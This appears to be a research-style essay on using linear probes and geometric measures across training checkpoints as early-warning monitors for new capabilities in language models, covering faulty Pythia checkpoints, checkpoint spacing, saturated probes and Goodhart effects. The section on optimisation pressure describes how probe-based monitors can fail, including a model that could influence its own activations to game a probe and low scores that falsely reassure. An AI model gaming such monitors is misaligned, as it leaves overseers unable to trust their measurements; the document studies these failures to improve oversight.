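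Xun switched to a fault-free copy of the model before continuing (the section "Whether a rising probe score gives warning of a new capability" discusses the results). Ravulapalli and Chadha also found duplicate weights in Pythia-2.8B and left that size out of their study.

The problem had built up over several uploads. In a February 2026 blog post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, W. Li traced five generations of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each generation has a "standard" version and a "deduped" version, the latter trained on data with repeated documents removed. The first two generations had no obvious faults. In the third, every checkpoint of both versions was a copy of a final checkpoint from the earlier generations. In the fourth, all the standard checkpoints were identical to one another and almost identical to the final deduped one.

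The fifth generation was harder to diagnose because it stored the weights in more than one format. Two kinds of file had the same fault as the fourth generation. A third kind, which splits the weights into several pieces, contained the deduped model's weights from the same step, so the result depended on which files a researcher's software loaded. EleutherAI, the organisation behind Pythia, was fixing the files when Li wrote the post.

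These faults produce believable curves. If every checkpoint is a copy of a finished model, probe scores are high from the first step, and a researcher might conclude that the network learned the variable almost immediately. A frozen probe and a refitted one would agree perfectly. With the split files, the curve would rise normally but come from the other version of the model, so comparing the two versions would seem to show a perfect replication.

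Xun's rule catches the first fault but not the second, because the split files differ from step to step. Comparing hashes between training runs as well as within them would catch both. Hashes also miss near-copies, since changing a single weight changes the hash. One can also measure each checkpoint's loss on a fixed text and compare it with the loss recorded during training. A company that probes its own model doesn't depend on public uploads, but it still copies files and converts their formats, so it needs the same checks.

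A checkpoint can be described incorrectly even when its weights are correct. Li originally asked whether Pythia-2.8B-deduped had been trained on the deduplicated data. Li briefly retrained the model on both the deduplicated and standard datasets, and the standard data consistently produced weights closer to the published ones. Li calls this convincing but not conclusive evidence of a mix-up.

Step numbers can also mislead. *Pythia*, an unsigned web page about the released training runs, explains that some older models used batches of about four million tokens, twice the later size. The project doubled those models' step labels so that the same label would mean the same amount of text processed across models. Their "step1000" is therefore step 500. Plotting scores against the number of training tokens avoids this confusion and accounts for changes in batch size during a run.

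### How far apart to space checkpoints

The spacing of checkpoints limits what a curve can show. Suppose a developer saves one every s steps. The probe score first crosses its threshold at the checkpoint from step t, and the behavioural score first crosses its own at step u. Each crossing happened at some point in the preceding s steps, so the true lead time lies between

u − t − s and u − t + s

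If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the measured lead is 2,000 steps, the true lead could be anything from 1,000 to 3,000. If both scores cross their thresholds at the same checkpoint, it's impossible to tell which crossed first.

Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. They are 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and the other 11 come before step 1,000. Even this spacing was too coarse for one study of indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Small Pythia models do worse than chance on this task for a period early in training. To measure that period in more detail, teys7007, in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, trained a 160-million-parameter model again from scratch and saved it every 50 steps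 during the period. Performance was lowest at step 2,850, between two of the original checkpoints.

Xun's eight checkpoints run from step 1,000 to step 143,000, each at roughly double the step number of the one before. One causal effect in the 12-billion-parameter model was detectable at step 8,000 but not at steps 4,000 or 16,000. With this spacing, the effect could have lasted for nearly 12,000 steps or only a few, and it could also be due to chance.

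Spacing checkpoints by a constant ratio works well early in training, when networks change fastest. Covering steps 1,000 to 1,000,000 in 10% increases takes about 73 intervals, compared with 999 at a fixed spacing of 1,000 steps. But the last of those 73 intervals is about 90,000 steps long. Frontier developers often care most about capabilities that appear late in pretraining or during post-training, and with gaps that wide, a capability could develop entirely between two checkpoints. A better schedule would start with constant ratios, switch to even spacing once the gaps reach the shortest useful lead time, and return to close spacing at the start of each new training stage.

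Keeping 1,000 checkpoints of the hypothetical model would take 2 petabytes for the weights alone. The developer could instead save often but keep only the latest 50 checkpoints, which would take 100 terabytes, plus a sparse permanent set. A probe that needs little compute would run on every checkpoint before deletion. If the probe's score changed, the developer would keep the neighbouring checkpoints for closer study. This fails if the chosen probes miss the change, because the weights will have been deleted by the time anybody thinks of a better variable to probe for. Measuring more often also produces more false alarms.

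Checkpoints from a single training run, however closely spaced, don't show how much results vary between runs. Van der Wal et al. (2025) built PolyPythias because small differences in starting conditions, such as the random seed, can change results significantly. It adds 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Repeating small runs like this gives a developer some idea of how much the timing of a transition varies by chance, but developers are unlikely to repeat a frontier run for that purpose.

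If an important checkpoint is missing, the developer can restart from an earlier one and save more often. The rerun will not exactly match the original unless the hardware and software add up numbers in the same order, because rounding errors accumulate. Li retrained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model from its published initial weights, using the same data but fewer processors. The cosine similarity between the retrained and published weights, which would be 1 if they pointed in exactly the same direction, was 0.9999 after 128 steps and 0.93 after 1,000. A rerun is therefore most useful for filling short gaps, and a developer who relies on one should first check that it reproduces the probe scores at the next saved checkpoint.

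## Whether a rising probe score gives warning of a new capability

A rising probe score is a useful warning only if four conditions hold. The score has to start well below its maximum, or it can't show when something changed. It has to rise before the model's behaviour changes, and early enough for someone to act. It has to stay low in most training runs where the capability never appears, because a score that rises in every run can't distinguish the runs that gain the capability from those that don't. And the model should use the information that the probe reads, or come to use it later, since otherwise the score may rise without a new capability following.

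High accuracy does not guarantee that a probe gives early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this within single responses rather than across a training run. The study used probes to predict when models of 7 to 8 billion parameters would get stuck repeating themselves. In one model, probes at every layer separated failed responses from healthy ones with an AUROC above 0.96. But in the 256 tokens before the repetition began, the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many tokens as the probe at the worst layer. Across 27 probes, AUROC correlated only weakly with how much warning each probe gave (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 is full agreement). A rule based only on response length also had an almost perfect AUROC, although it never fired until the response had reached its maximum length.

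Anything that changes in the first 1% of training will come before every capability that appears later, even if the two are unrelated. A rising probe score is therefore a useful warning only if it predicts new capabilities better than the step count alone does.

### A score that starts at its maximum

Xun followed six Pythia models from step 1,000 to step 143,000, testing them on narrow questions with known answers. Some questions included distracting words, and some had correct answers that went against what the model would normally predict. At each checkpoint, Xun measured how well a linear probe could predict the correct label from the activations, and how well the model's own preference for an answer matched that label. The table gives both measures as AUROC for the four sizes with complete results.

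| Model | Probe, all checkpoints | Own answers, step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | at least 0.990 | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-2.8B | at least 0.990 | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | at least 0.990 | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | at least 0.990 | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.909 |

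Xun concludes that the results support using probes as early-warning sensors "strongly and unconditionally". They do support using probes to monitor what a model represents at a given moment. From step 1,000 onwards, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 is a good way to check whether the activations contain a particular piece of information.

A warning should also indicate when the capability will appear, and this probe's score can't do that. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.95. Every model's score is above it at the first checkpoint, so each model crossed it somewhere in the first 1,000 steps. If a model's own answers improve at step u, the lead time is between u − 1,000 and u steps. That range depends only on u, so nobody can calculate it until the answers have improved.

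The alarm also doesn't distinguish the models that learned the tasks from those that didn't. The probe scored at least 0.990 on Pythia-1B too, but that model's own answers reached only 0.711. Flagging every model at step 1,000, without using a probe, would have produced the same warnings.

The study has no score for an untrained network either, so it can't show how much of the 0.990 came from training. That share can be small. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight finished language models for two geometric constraints. For one constraint, the scores were 0.718 to 0.739 on the finished models and 0.676 to 0.690 on networks with random weights.

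Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested probes on an untrained network as well as on trained checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model, and found that the score had almost no room to rise after the first trained checkpoint. Each probe classified whether a piece of Python, such as the word "for", was serving its usual function or merely appearing somewhere else, such as in a comment. Across 164 such constructs, median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint (4.2 billion tokens into a run of about two trillion), and 0.999 at the end.

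Meanwhile, the model was probably still learning to use these constructs. Wilam switched off the neurons that responded most strongly to each one and measured how much worse the model became at predicting tokens that the grammar fixes. The median extra loss across 16 constructs, compared with switching off random neurons, was 0.06 at the first checkpoint, 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the trend is upwards, and a probe curve stuck at 0.998 would not have shown it.

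A harder target might leave the probe score more room to rise. Wilam trained probes to separate two roles of the same word, such as "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension, but those probes saturated as well. The probe's margin, which measures how far the two kinds of case lie from the boundary between them, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8, while the model's reliance on the neurons grew steadily.

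Another option is to reverse the direction of prediction. An ordinary probe predicts the variables z from the activations f(x). Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, also predict the activations from the variables:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant, and E is the average over inputs. The reverse score is the share of variation in the activations that the variables account for. A wide network with random weights can score close to 1 on the ordinary probe, because some weighted sum of enough random functions of the input will match almost any smooth target. Its reverse score stays low because most of its activity is unrelated to the variables.

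In one simulation, two trained networks both had an ordinary r² of 1.000 but had reverse scores of 0.78 and 0.99. The only difference was that one was trained with a penalty on large weights. A saturated probe score can therefore hide large differences between networks.

It is unclear whether the reverse score would work as a warning, because Kutluozen and colleagues compared finished vision models with untrained ones and didn't follow the score through training. Among three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision models, the ordinary score rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, but the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Larger models apparently represent more things, so each set of variables makes up a smaller share of the total. A developer who expected the reverse score to rise with capability could misread the curve.

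### Information the model may not use

Xun also ran a causal test at every checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations and measuring the change in the model's preference for the right answer. Edits of the same size in random directions provided the comparison:

z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, which Xun counts as no effect. In four of the other five, z was negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made the model less likely to give it. All four were in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive result outside the range was for the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000. If the probe's direction had no effect, about two of the 48 would still fall outside the range by chance, so these five are weak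 evidence of an effect.

Xun reads the results as showing that information becomes readable long before it causally affects the model's answers, but the test was too insensitive to establish this for the larger models. The largest effect in the study was 0.016 on the model's answer score. A typical random edit changed that score by 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so a small real effect would have gone undetected.

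The edit also had a fixed length of 1, while the natural size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 over the 12-billion-parameter run, so the edit went from 26 times the natural size to less than half of it. Xun found equally flat results at other strengths, which makes this mismatch a less likely explanation for the null results. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, edits along the probe's directions reliably changed the predicted moves, so the method can work when a network relies on what the probe reads.

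*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a more severe failure in OLMo-2-1B, using sequences produced by hidden Markov processes. A linear probe accurately read the probabilities of the hidden states, but interventions on that information failed completely, even when the researchers replaced the model's full activations at the chosen point. A rise in such a probe's score during training would give no reason to expect a change in behaviour.

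Even when a model does come to use the information a probe detects, the delay between detection and use may reveal little about the capability. A language model turns its last activations into predictions through a matrix of weights called the readout, which it also has to learn. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 produces activations that favour the wrong verb, "is", when passed through its own readout. The same activations favour "are" when passed through the finished model's readout. *Learning to Read Out* found that linear probes could tell singular from plural subjects before the model's own readout expressed the difference.

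The paper then compares three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout matrix's learning rate. A higher rate closed the gap between probe and behaviour sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Each model was trained only once, but the result suggests that some of the lead time early in training comes from an optimiser setting. A developer who measured a lead of 500 steps on one model could lose it on the next by changing only this learning rate.

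### A collapse that comes before every late capability

RankMe, the number of directions that a network's activations effectively use, avoids the problem of a saturated probe because it isn't a probe at all. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, took the last-layer activations for 200 examples of each task, found their singular values σᵢ (the strength of the activity along each independent direction) and computed

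RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

RankMe is 10 when ten directions are equally strong, and about 1.4 when there are two directions and one has 90% of the total strength.

Billa trained networks of 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, including copying digits, sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. A network counted as having acquired a task once it got at least half of the answers right at three checkpoints in a row. RankMe fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps in every network and on every task, then recovered. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its low point before acquisition for all three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) in all six networks, which Billa calls a 100% precursor rate.

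That 100% rate follows almost entirely from the timing. Billa defines hard tasks as those that networks acquire late. The collapse happens early on every task, so it will precede the acquisition of hard tasks whether or not the two are related. The end of the learning rate's initial warm-up also has a precursor rate of 100%, because it came at step 1,000 in all these runs, and the earliest acquisition of a hard task at the middle level came at step 2,600. When Billa counts all three levels, the rate for RankMe drops to 89% in two of the networks.

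A fair test would include cases where the capability never emerged. The smallest network never reached 50% on the hardest multiplication problems, although RankMe collapsed on multiplication in that network too. Billa's precursor rate excludes this case because it covers only tasks that the network learned. RankMe also failed to predict which hard task a network would learn first.

Billa's most striking claim is that RankMe recovered in Pythia-2.8B about 49,000 steps before the model reached 24% accuracy on a logical deduction task, which requires working out the order of several objects. RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. By the rule used for the small networks, which requires 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, Pythia-2.8B hadn't acquired the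 task.

Pythia-410M had a similar collapse in RankMe but did not gain the capability. Its RankMe on the same task also reached its minimum at step 32, at 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Anyone who treated the collapse as a warning would have wrongly expected Pythia-410M to gain the same capability as the larger model.

Whether an internal measure appears to give early warning also depends on the behavioural measure it is compared with. Billa found that the probability a network gave to the correct answer reached the midpoint of its eventual rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically no higher than 15%. The collapse preceded the midpoint in only 22% of the hard cases in the 85-million-parameter network. An internal measure that leads accuracy may therefore give no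 earlier warning than a more sensitive behavioural test.

### Comparing single tokens with whole answers

Billa also fitted linear probes to predict the correct answer from the activations, and found that at the last checkpoint before acquisition they did much better than the networks. But the probes were scored on each token separately, while the networks had to get the whole answer right. If a network gets each of n tokens right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ.

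For two-digit addition, this accounts for most of the gap in the smaller networks. The table treats every sum as three tokens long.

| Network | Network, whole answer | Probe, per token | Probe accuracy cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 parameters | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 1.8 million | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 7.4 million | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 25.2 million | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 85 million | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

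In the network with 1.8 million parameters, a probe accuracy of 0.76 is equivalent to only 0.44 for whole answers, which is close to the behavioural accuracy of 0.41. This conversion is rough, since about 40% of the sums have two digits. In the 7.4-million-parameter network, a real difference between probe and behavioural accuracy remains after the conversion.

Copying five digits doesn't fit this pattern. In the smallest network, the probe was right on 81% of tokens. If errors were independent and equally likely at each digit, 0.81⁵, or 35%, of whole answers would be correct, but the network copied none correctly. Uneven errors could still explain that result. If the probe got four digits right every time and the fifth almost never, it would average about 80% per token but get almost no whole answers right.

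Probe errors can't explain why the 85-million-parameter network copied only 26% of answers correctly. The probe scored 0.96 on that network, and an error rate of 4% per token can spoil at most 5 × 4% = 20% of five-token answers, however the errors are distributed. At least 80% of whole answers should therefore have been readable from the activations, so the activations contained information that the network wasn't yet using.

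That meets one condition for a warning, but the warning could come very shortly before the capability. Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps at this stage. The comparison comes from step 400, and the 85-million-parameter network passed 50% on copying at the next checkpoint, step 500. The comparison doesn't show when the probe score first rose, and a developer who saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have missed both the rise in the score and the improvement in copying.

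### Questions that leave the test set

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, studied a case in which behaviour gave almost no warning of a new capability. A network with 30 million parameters learned to follow chains of relations in an invented world, answering questions such as "the teacher of the brother of Ana" from 40 possible answers. When the questions were English-like sentences, the network took 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations. During that time, it never answered more than 3 of 40 test questions with four relations correctly, but it then mastered four-relation questions in eight epochs.

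An internal signal would have been most valuable during the long period before the network could answer correctly. Lam-Muir fitted a linear probe to predict the answers to questions that the network hadn't yet answered correctly. The probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a probe on an untrained network and 4.8% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was.

The advantage over that baseline is tiny, and the reported p-value of 0.013 doesn't test it, because it compares the probe with probes fitted to shuffled labels, which averaged 2.9%. The evidence is better for a second network, trained on the same kind of questions written in abstract symbols. Its probe reached 10.2%, against a frequency baseline of 4.6%, and none of 1,000 probes fitted to shuffled labels did better than 6.4%. The network therefore contained some information about the answer before it could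 give it, but far too little to say that it had already worked the answer out.

To use this signal as a warning, someone would have to show that it grew as the network came closer to acquiring the capability. Lam-Muir planned to repeat the probe at successive checkpoints but gave up because the test used only questions that the network still got wrong. As the network learned, the questions it began to answer correctly dropped out, so the test set changed from one checkpoint to the next.

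The curve could mislead a developer by falling as the network improves. Suppose the probe is right on 20% of 50 easy questions and 5% of 50 hard ones, for an average of 12.5%. If the network then learns to answer the easy questions, they leave the test and the average falls to 5%, even though the network represents the remaining questions as it did before.

The usual remedy is to follow the same questions throughout training. Lam-Muir looked for a set of questions that covered each of the 40 answers at least twice and stayed eligible from one checkpoint to the next. No pair of neighbouring checkpoints had such a set, so Lam-Muir published no curve. Only 54.6% of eligible questions were still eligible at the following checkpoint, and 8.9% had dropped out because the network had learned them.

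A larger pool of questions might have solved this. After a run has finished, researchers can also pick out the questions the network learned last and follow only those until it learns the first of them. This keeps the test set fixed, but it can only check the method in hindsight. The problem affects probes for a world state less. The colour of a square in Othello is a fair test whether or not the network's next move is legal, so researchers have no reason to drop any positions.

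### An earlier checkpoint of a robot model

The evidence so far comes from probes for answers or syntax, or from measures of geometry. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to a world model in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. Their probes used its activations to predict how the model's own encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. As a baseline, they fitted the same probes to the encoding of the current scene.

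In the finished model, the activations outperformed this baseline at every distance, and r² for 30 steps ahead ranged from 0.52 to 0.67 across four sets of tasks. Molinari and colleagues report little evidence of a world model in an earlier checkpoint, where the baseline sometimes did better than the activations.

That fits the idea that a world model forms during training, but one earlier checkpoint can't show when it formed. The study also doesn't compare the probe scores with the robot's performance at the two checkpoints, so lead time can't be calculated. Versions of OpenVLA trained further on the tested tasks gave weaker evidence of a world model than the general version did. If the extra training improved the robot's performance on those tasks, as intended, the probe score fell while the skill rose.

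### A forecast that passed blind tests in small models

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but only for induction, the simple capability of continuing a repeated sequence. Induction depends on two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses those marks to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. Because the induction head relies on these marks, a previous-token head should form before the model can do induction.

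Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting conditions. The alarm for induction went off when a previous-token head directed at least 10% of its attention to the preceding token. Howe counted induction as learned once the model predicted repeated text better by a fixed amount at two evaluations in a row. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the model met this test, about 15% of the training time needed to learn induction. Runs with earlier alarms almost always learned induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977).

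A simple threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it was happening. Howe therefore argues that researchers should always report lead time with the correlation.

The study also included 15 runs in which induction couldn't form, either because the training data never repeated anything or because the network had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of them. Howe then tried to make the method fail with a "trap" language, in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. In ten runs that could never learn induction, the previous-token head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten.

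The fix was to require both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in the model's predictions on repeated text at the same evaluation. This combined alarm never went off in the blocked trap runs, and it gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn induction. The appropriate version of the alarm produced no false alarms across 33 blocked runs of all kinds, but an alarm with a real false-alarm rate of 9% would still produce none in 33 runs about one time in 20.

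Howe also fixed the forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new runs. With a wider network, all ten runs learned induction within the predicted interval, and with a new language, nine of ten did. However, halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between alarm and capability, so a lead measured in steps does not carry over to a different learning rate. The alarm's relative timing was more stable. Across 80 runs, it came 74% to 90% of the way to induction, and a rule based on that range was correct for all five runs at a learning rate not used to derive it.

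The same order appears in larger models, but their checkpoints are too far apart to measure the delay between the two. In Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score was already high after 1.07 billion tokens, while induction was still almost absent. Induction had appeared by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. Xun's measurements begin at that checkpoint, step 1,000, so any similar build-up in the variables Xun probed would have ended before the first measurement.

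Two obstacles arise with a frontier model. Researchers already knew which component induction depends on, but few of the capabilities that worry developers have a known precursor. Developers also train a frontier model only once and have no matching run in which the capability is blocked.

Small models can partly fill that gap. In the bug-finding example, a developer might believe that a model has to track a program's counter before it can find bugs. The developer could train some small models on ordinary code with bug reports, and others on code where the counter matters but no bugs are identified. If the counter probe's score rises just as much in the second group, the probe measures an ability to follow programs and gives no specific warning about finding bugs. The developer could then try an approach based on Howe's combined alarm, treating the rise as a warning only if results on simple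 bug-finding tests also improve slightly at the same checkpoint.

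## What happens to a probe score when training pushes on it

A probe that gives good warning in one training run can stop doing so once its score starts to influence training. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. For probes, the pattern is the link between a score and a capability. Optimisation pressure is any process, in training or in choosing between models, that favours a higher or lower score.

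Training can push a probe score up or down. A developer may favour high scores because they want a more capable model, or low scores because they have to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In the second case, if the score falls but the capability stays, the low score is falsely reassuring.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together. To see how each applies to probes, suppose a developer uses a probe for a program's counter to estimate how well a model finds bugs.

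In regressional Goodhart, the score is the capability plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. The checkpoint with the best counter score is probably better than average at tracking the counter, but chance in the selection of test examples probably also raised its score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds over the usual range of scores but not beyond it. Among ordinary models, those that track the counter better may find more bugs, because losing track of it is a common cause of their mistakes. Once a model almost never loses track, other weaknesses limit its bug-finding, and raising the probe score from 99% to 99.9% doesn't help it find more bugs.

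Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the score without raising the capability. If the developer adds training programs with the counter's value written in a comment beside each line, the model may learn to copy the number. Its probe score on these programs then rises, but it gets no better at finding bugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimising for its score then makes answers longer but no better.

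Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as an employee whose bonus depends on the score or, in principle, a model that can influence its own activations and has something to gain from doing so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this case because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and notes that its results might not hold for stronger ones. A probe can also fail without such an agent, because an optimiser that adjusts weights to lower a loss can break the link between score and capability.

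### How a score comes under pressure

Training pushes on a probe's score most directly when the score is part of the loss or the reward. If it is part of the loss, the optimiser calculates how each weight affects the score and changes the weights accordingly. If it is part of the reward, the algorithm uses only information about which attempts scored well, which is less precise but pushes in the same direction.

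The probe can also read a different network from the one in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a probe to a frozen judge model, which reads another model's answers, and uses the probe's output as the reward. Training cannot change how the judge represents a given answer, so the probe does not go out of date as the other model changes. But that model can still learn to write answers that score higher than they should. The 3,766 labels for the reward probe cost about $2.43, so expense is little obstacle to using probes this way.

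Developers also put pressure on a probe score when they use it to choose training data, settings or checkpoints. No gradient passes through the probe, and each decision may look like ordinary engineering. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation can have an effect like training on it directly, especially when developers have many things they can adjust.

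The third route is the accidental leak of the probe's test examples and labels into the training data. The network can then memorise them, which raises the probe's score on those examples but not on new ones. To keep public evaluation datasets out of training, Anthropic uses canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text placed in a dataset so that developers can find and remove copies of it. If a program produces the labels, a simpler safeguard is to generate new examples for each measurement. Replacing 10,000 examples that experts labelled by hand would be far more expensive.

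### Choosing the best of 20 runs

Selection by people is the easiest route to quantify. Suppose a developer trains 20 small models with different settings and keeps the one with the highest probe score. Following Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, write the score as

S = C + N

where C is the capability and N is noise, meaning everything else that affects the score. Suppose C and N are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning score averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.

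The expected capability of a model with score s is

E[C | S = s] = s × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(N)) = s/2

The winner's expected capability is therefore 1.32, and the other half of its apparent lead is noise. The selection was still worthwhile, since a model chosen at random would have an expected capability of 0. The table compares this selection with one based on a perfect measurement of capability.

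| Runs compared | Average winning score | Winner's average capability | Average capability with a perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Noise always makes up half of the winning score, but the overstatement grows from 0.82 to 1.77 as the developer compares more runs. If the developer instead keeps the model that appears least dangerous, the same arithmetic makes the score understate the model's capability. The lowest of 20 scores averages −2.64, while that model's capability averages −1.32.

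*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, while Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both are right, about different things. Halving the winning score gives a fair estimate of the winner's capability, but halving all 20 scores leaves their order unchanged, so the developer still cannot tell which model is really the best.

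If all the noise came from the choice of test examples, using four times as many would cut its variance to 0.25 and raise the winner's average capability to 1.67. Retesting the original winner on new examples would also reveal the overstatement, because its second score would average 1.32. But some noise persists when the examples change. If one run's data included many programs laid out like those in the test set, new examples with the same layout would give another inflated score. Only a different kind of measurement, such as a test of bug-finding, would reveal that inflation.

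Assuming that noise is normally distributed is also optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normal noise makes selection less effective but not harmful. But if extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the goal.

Leaked test examples could produce such errors. Suppose each of the 20 runs has a 5% chance of a leak that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its capability. At least one run will have a leak 64% of the time, and when that happens, a run with a leak will almost certainly score highest. The average top score rises from 2.64 to about 7.6, while the average capability of the top-scoring run falls from 1.32 to about 0.6. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to check the data.

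### A case where the pressure helped

Training a network to improve its probe score can also improve the underlying capability. Gupta and colleagues showed this in December 2025 with small networks that learned to solve a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. The cube has 24 coloured squares and can always be solved in 11 moves or fewer. The standard network saw the starting colours and learned to predict the best sequence of moves. Its training data never showed the colours after each move, so it had to work them out.

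A second network first learned to predict the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves, and only then learned to solve the cube. A third learned both tasks at once, with the loss

L = L_moves + L_state

L_state = Σᵢ cross-entropy(Wᵢh, sᵢ)

Here h is the list of last-layer activations, sᵢ is the true colour of square i, and Wᵢ is a table of weights with one row for each of the six colours. Cross-entropy is small when the network gives the true colour a high probability. Apart from the number of rows, Wᵢ has the same form as the linear probe for square E6 in Othello-GPT, so the third network's training loss included a set of world-state probes.

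Newly fitted probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from both of these networks than from the standard one. For the causal test, the team edited the activations to represent a different cube, equally far from being solved but sharing no good next move with the original, and checked whether the network's top prediction suited the new cube. This test also succeeded more often in both networks than in the standard one. Finally, the team applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 for failing. The networks that had learned to predict the state improved more, especially on cubes that needed many moves.

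The team trained five networks for each method and kept the test positions almost entirely separate from the training positions, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck or memorisation. The second network saw extra data, but the third didn't and still outperformed the standard one. The causal test is harder to interpret because the edits used the probes' own directions. Better probes allow cleaner edits, which may explain some of the higher success rate, rather than the networks relying more on the cube's state. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress on one model and one task.

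The same probe score means different things in the two networks. In the standard network, a representation of the cube forms only because it helps to predict moves, so a high score is some evidence of progress towards solving the cube. The second network is trained for a high score from the start. By the end of its first stage, a probe should be able to read most of the cube, even though the network has not yet been trained to choose moves that solve it. An alarm threshold based on standard networks would trigger a false alarm at that point.

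Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "emergent" only if the task does not require the network to output the variable directly. A developer who adds a task that does require this needs a new threshold for the probe score, based on other networks trained in the same way. If an earlier model was trained without that task, the two models' probe scores are no longer comparable.

### Adding state prediction to models for robot control

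Other direct tests of world-state information come from latent world models, which are networks used to plan movements. They turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how an action will change that state. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the latent state of a goal image. If the latent state omits an object's position, the planner cannot determine whether the object is in the right place.

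*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) adds to the training loss a linear probe for each quantity that decides whether the task succeeds. Each probe has to read its quantity from both the real and the predicted latent states. The researchers discard the probes after training, and the planner uses only the latent states.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) also adds a prediction task solely to shape the latent states. The table shows how often planning succeeded on three tasks.

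| Where the extra task applied | Push-T | OG-Bench Cube | Three balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91.2% | 66.4% | 1.1% |
| Real latent states only | 94.4% | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| Real and predicted latent states | 95.2% | 70.0% | 81.2% |

The gains were small where the model already did fairly well and very large on the task where it almost always failed. The most likely explanation is that the ordinary loss had left out information that the planner needed for the third task.

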